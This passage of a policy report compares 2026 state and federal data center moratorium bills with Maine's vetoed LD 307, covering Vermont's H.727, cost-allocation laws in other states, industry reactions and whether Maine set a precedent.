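| Maine, LD 307 | 20 MW | To November 1, 2027 | None for particular projects | Governor vetoed it April 24, override failed April 29 |
| New York, bill | 20 MW | One year | Projects already under construction; centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Passed June 4, unsigned on December 2 |
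| New York, executive order | 50 MW | Until the state finishes its study, up to about a year | Applications complete by July 14; local permits; the same four uses | In force since July 14 |
| Texas, governor's orders | Large centers for grid connections, any size for environmental permits | Until the audits are complete | Many projects outside the grid order | In force since August 3 and September 21 |
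| Georgia, HB 1012 | Any new data center | To March 1, 2027 | Approvals issued before July 1, 2026 | Not enacted by July |
| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | Any new data center | To November 2029 | None reported | Failed |
| South Carolina | 5 MW | Until the state adopts an oversight framework | None reported | Not enacted by July |
| Vermont | Any new data center | To July 2030 | None reported | Not enacted by July |

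New York's exemption for projects under construction might have changed the argument over Jay. The mill's owner could have claimed that its demolition work counted as construction, and the state could have answered that clearing a mill is not building a data center. The exemption would have settled the dispute only if the law defined when construction starts.

Neither Oklahoma nor Wisconsin had statewide restrictions on data centers before Maine voted, although some accounts suggested otherwise. Lawmakers in both states introduced moratorium bills, but the bills failed. The confusion about Oklahoma may come from the Seminole Nation, which in March banned data center development on its own lands there. Wisconsin's bill was unusually broad because it would have prohibited the operation of existing data centers.

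Moratorium bills also failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire and South Dakota. On August 5, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) described state politicians as "iffy" about following New York, although Abbott had announced his first pause two days earlier. By then, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

Voters in other states were also restricting data centers directly. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban, a higher share than in any Maine town with a reported result. In November, voters in eight states faced 41 local or state measures on data centers (Merino, 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*).

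### Vermont's H.727

Vermont's Legislature passed a data center bill, H.727, in 2026, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it. The House tried to override the veto on May 29, a month after Maine's attempt. The vote was 83 to 52 in favor, short of the 90 votes needed with 135 members voting.

| | Maine, LD 307 | Vermont, H.727 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bill | Temporary pause and a study council | Regulation |
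| Date of the House override vote | April 29 | May 29 |
| Yes | 72 | 83 |
| No | 65 | 52 |
| Share in favor | 53% | 61% |
| Votes needed | 92 | 90 |
| Short by | 20 | 7 |

The two votes are weak evidence that supporters of Maine's bill would have done better with a regulatory one. The states have different legislatures and governors, and Mills had a particular project in mind. Some Maine members also opposed LD 307 because it had no exemption for Jay, an objection that would not apply to rules that let any compliant project proceed.

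Vermont's vote shows that a regulatory approach doesn't guarantee a governor's approval. A governor who worries about discouraging investment may object to strict permanent rules as much as to a pause. A 15-month delay with a known end could cost a developer less than conditions that last as long as the data center.

H.727, the Vermont bill that Scott vetoed, was also separate from the state's proposed moratorium, S.205, which would have stopped construction until 2030. News reports that group Vermont with Maine can therefore mislead. Alex McWard, a policy specialist at NCSL, briefed legislators on both subjects in February. *Data Centers* (McWard, 2026), a presentation on H.727, listed the main ways states were handling data centers' energy use: incentives for efficient technology, reporting requirements, impact studies and regulation of utility rates. Five days later, *VT Data Center Overview*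 (McWard, 2026) covered moratoriums and studies similar to S.205.

### What states did instead of pausing

Most moratorium bills failed, but many other data center bills passed. By the time most states had finished their first 2026 sessions, 16 had enacted a total of 30 data center laws, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026). Several of these laws address who pays for the grid, the central question in Maine's debate.

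| State | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Contracts for 150 MW or more | The data center covers the added cost of serving it, and the contract must benefit other customers |
| Florida | Large-scale data centers | Utilities may not charge households or small businesses for data center costs, and towns may refuse projects |
| Nebraska | Large users, including data centers | Yearly reports, an agreement with affected communities, and payment for dismantling the site |
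| Oklahoma | 75 MW or more | Separate rates, service terms of at least 10 years, and notice to neighbors within 60 days of a land purchase |
| South Dakota | 10 MW or more | The data center repays all the costs it causes, even if it leaves, and the state may not override local limits |
| Tennessee | Existing and proposed data centers | The owner pays for the infrastructure it needs, and a utility must show that data centers did not cause a rate increase |

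Oklahoma and South Dakota, conservative states where a moratorium had little chance, each rejected a pause and then passed cost rules. This suggests that many legislators who would not stop data centers were still willing to make them pay more.

Most data center proposals in Maine are small by national standards, so a threshold copied from a larger state could exempt them. The Jay project, at 82 MW, would fall under Oklahoma's law but not Alabama's, and Loring, at 26 MW, would fall under South Dakota's but not Oklahoma's.

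These laws would also protect Maine less than they protect the states that wrote them. In Alabama and Florida, utilities own most of the power plants that serve their customers, so state regulators can assign the cost of a new plant to a data center. Maine's regulators cannot do that, because most of the state's power comes from the regional market.

Tennessee's requirement for a written finding is attractive because it forces utilities to explain rate increases. But an increase usually has several causes, and a utility might be able to blame almost all of it on others, such as storms or fuel prices. How well the rule works will depend on whether regulators or consumer advocates can check the calculation.

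Nebraska's law also makes the owner pay to take apart a closed data center, a cost that worried people at Maine's listening sessions.

Pennsylvania went further than the states in the table. Its governor called the new rules the "strictest guardrails in the nation", according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. Developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits. The consent rule answers much of Mills's objection to LD 307. Under rules like these, Jay could have accepted its data center while Lewiston refused one, and the state would still have set minimum standards. But the consent rule would not give a say to neighboring towns or to customers who share regional electricity costs.

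At least 38 states offer tax incentives designed for data centers, and lawmakers in at least 28 proposed changing theirs in 2026. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio froze incentives. Bernard (2026), who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives, down from about 32 percent in an earlier set of bills. Some of the newer incentives reward developers for reducing harm. Maine's LD 713 was therefore part of a wider move away from incentives, although a few states, including New Hampshire and Rhode Island, considered new ones.

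Delaware's legislature voted on June 24 to ban nondisclosure agreements that hide large data center projects from the public, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July. Similar bills stalled in nine states, including Florida, Georgia and Maryland. A broader Florida law allows secrecy but requires the public release of development agreements after 12 months. That could be too late to help a town like Jay, where officials learned of the plan from a newspaper. A ban would do more, though a developer can still avoid disclosure by waiting to approach the town.

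Oregon chose to study the issue, as Maine did after the veto. Oregon's advisory committee heard from outside experts, and a report followed in December 2026, the same month that Maine's Advisory Council was taking comments on its draft. A study is the cheapest option and can lead to better rules, but it doesn't protect residents while officials write it. New York is the clearest example of a state that combined a study with protection in the meantime.

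Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, argued for regulation over pauses in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Regulation is better for permanent protection because a moratorium expires, but the two can be combined. LD 307 would have created a study council along with its pause, and New York is using the pause in its order to finish the study that later permits will rely on.

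### Congress and federal policy

On March 25, before Maine's vote, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to S&P Global (2026), the bill would stop construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing ones nationwide until Congress passed broad AI legislation that included government review of AI products before their release.

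Unlike LD 307, the federal bill uses data centers to pressure Congress to regulate AI itself. If Congress could not agree on AI rules, construction would stay frozen indefinitely. S&P Global thought the bill's broad scope and vague plan "suggest theatrics".

Support for a national moratorium grew after the November elections. On November 17, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for one (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Developers could not avoid a national moratorium by moving from Maine to Massachusetts, as they could with a state one. But it would also stop projects in places where power lines have spare capacity and a data center might lower other customers' bills. President Trump supports data center construction and would be unlikely to sign a moratorium.

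Congress made more progress on costs. By September the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A state commission could hold a proceeding, reject the idea and still comply. The bill would add little in Maine, where the PUC had already opened an inquiry on the subject.

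As of early December, no federal law appears to have stopped states from pausing data centers. Trump's 2025 order to speed up federal permits does not override state permitting, and the New York and Texas pauses rely on state powers. Federal regulators have more influence over the grid. FERC's June decision to let large users connect faster could conflict with a state's attempt to hold back connections in a region FERC regulates. This is less of a problem for Texas, where most of the grid lies outside FERC's usual jurisdiction.

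### How the industry responded

Sentinel withdrew from the Jay project in June, the clearest change of plans linked to Maine's debate. The mill's developer blamed the withdrawal on the public fight over data centers. No large technology company was behind the Jay, Sanford or Loring proposals, so those companies had little to cancel in Maine. Most of the opposition to LD 307 came from business groups.

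New York's pause caused much more alarm. Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared it would encourage Democrats around the country to add restrictions. More money was also at stake. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the affected projects at $10 billion, though a pause of about a year might only delay many of them.

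The technology companies made their voluntary White House pledge to protect consumers from higher power prices in March, before Maine's House had voted on LD 307, so it was not a response to the bill's passage. Rising prices in PJM, where the companies have many data centers, are a more likely reason.

McGuireWoods advised developers to get involved before lawmakers write the rules. It suggested making clean energy commitments, researching public opinion and taking part in the legislative process. The firm expected other states to copy the laws in Oklahoma, Tennessee and Florida. Law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients that they need help, but the advice makes sense because a developer with enough money can plan around an exit fee or a separate electricity rate more easily than around a ban of uncertain length.

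Construction unions in Maine had wanted lawmakers to give more weight to building jobs. New York tried to address that interest in its executive order, which calls for guidance on local hiring, apprenticeships, union participation and "prevailing wages", the standard pay for a trade in an area. LD 307 gave labor a seat on its council but included no commitments about the work that would follow the pause. Similar terms might have made the bill easier for unions to accept, although workers would still have had to wait for the jobs.

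### Did Maine set a precedent?

Maine was the first state whose legislature passed a pause. Several states had the same idea earlier, however, and the dates make it hard to argue that the others copied Maine's vote:

- December 2025: Hochul and New York lawmakers were considering new restrictions for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Grows Skeptical of Data Centers as Energy Costs Rise* (2025).
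- February 10, 2026: NCSL counted moratorium bills in six states, two days before Sachs proposed adding a pause to LD 307.
- March 6: Good Jobs First had found bills in at least 11 states besides Maine, as listed in News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).
- March 25: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the national bill.
- April 14: Maine's Legislature enacted LD 307.
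- July: NCSL's count had reached 15 states.

At least 12 of the 15 states, including Maine, had a proposal before the April vote. The other three appear to be Delaware, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Lawmakers there may have acted after seeing Maine's result, but the March count was only a minimum, so some could have filed earlier.

New York is the most important test because it came closest to repeating what Maine did. Senator Liz Krueger and Assembly member Anna Kelles first introduced a bill for a three-year moratorium, with Gonzalez as a leading cosponsor, according to the Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*. The version that passed in June shortened the moratorium to one year. Maine's 15-month proposal may have influenced that change, but ordinary bargaining in Albany would explain it just as well.

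The shared 20 MW threshold is also weak evidence of copying. ISO New England uses the same figure to decide which projects to include in its large-load forecast, so lawmakers in both states could have taken it from the power industry.

Statements by sponsors would be stronger evidence of Maine's influence, but no sponsor in another state appears to have credited Maine with the idea. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Gonzalez's office promoted the bill as the first in the nation if signed, which was possible because Maine's governor had vetoed LD 307. Abbott said the Texas pause was needed to protect that state's grid, water and residents.

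People who follow the industry treated Maine as a landmark. Data Center Watch (2026) wrote in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that Maine had nearly become the first state with a moratorium. Such coverage probably made a statewide pause seem more realistic to lawmakers elsewhere. This influence was modest and is hard to separate from the effects of rising electricity prices and local protests, which were pushing states in the same direction.

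Grohoski has resubmitted LD 307's moratorium for 2027, and Maine may now be able to learn from New York. New York's measures specify two things that LD 307 left unclear: whether a data center's possible power use counts toward the threshold, and which applications or projects are far enough along to be exempt from the pause.
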